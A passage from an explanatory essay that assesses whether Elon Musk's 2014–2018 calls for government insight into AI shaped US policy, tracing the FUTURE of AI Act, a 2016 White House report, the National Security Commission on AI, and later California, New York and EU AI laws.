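No official act from 2014 to 2018 can be confidently traced to Musk. The FUTURE of AI Act appeared five months after the governors' meeting, but its sponsors' stated aim differed from his, and it failed. LegiScan's *FUTURE of Artificial Intelligence Act of 2017* (2017) records that the Senate referred its version to a committee the day it was introduced, and lists the bill as dead.

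Officials sometimes moved towards the insight Musk wanted. In an October 2016 report on AI, the Obama White House recommended that a federal subcommittee monitor progress and tell senior officials about important milestones, and that companies keep the government informed. Obama had met Musk the year before, but many other people had also advised the White House, and it concluded in the report that fears about general AI should have little effect on current policy. Musk may still have been right when he told Ducey in 2017 that the government "does not even have insight", since a new administration had taken over and could easily ignore the recommendations.

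In August 2018, a few weeks before Musk told Rogan that nobody had listened, Congress created a National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence to study the technology and make recommendations. The commission was a kind of insight committee, but it focused mainly on keeping the United States ahead of its rivals, and Musk had called such competition a likely cause of a third world war.

Musk's clearest influence was on public discussion. Scherer cited Musk's MIT remark to show that even industry leaders wanted regulation, and journalists asked governors and roboticists about regulating AI when they might not otherwise have had to address it. That may have made later laws easier to pass, but nobody has measured the effect.

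Some recent laws follow the order Musk proposed, in which governments study AI before regulating it. In 2025, California passed its law on large AI developers after a group of experts had studied the subject for the governor. The law requires safety plans and incident reports, and a state department must recommend each year whether to update the law's definitions. It also specifies some details that Musk had not, applying to models above a stated amount of computing and setting fines of up to $1 million per violation. New York's law, which takes effect in January 2027, relies on similar reports and creates an office to receive them.

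California's law doesn't require outside audits, so the state depends largely on what companies and their employees tell it. The European Union's AI Act goes further, because the European Commission can demand documents from the developers of general-purpose models and evaluate the models itself.
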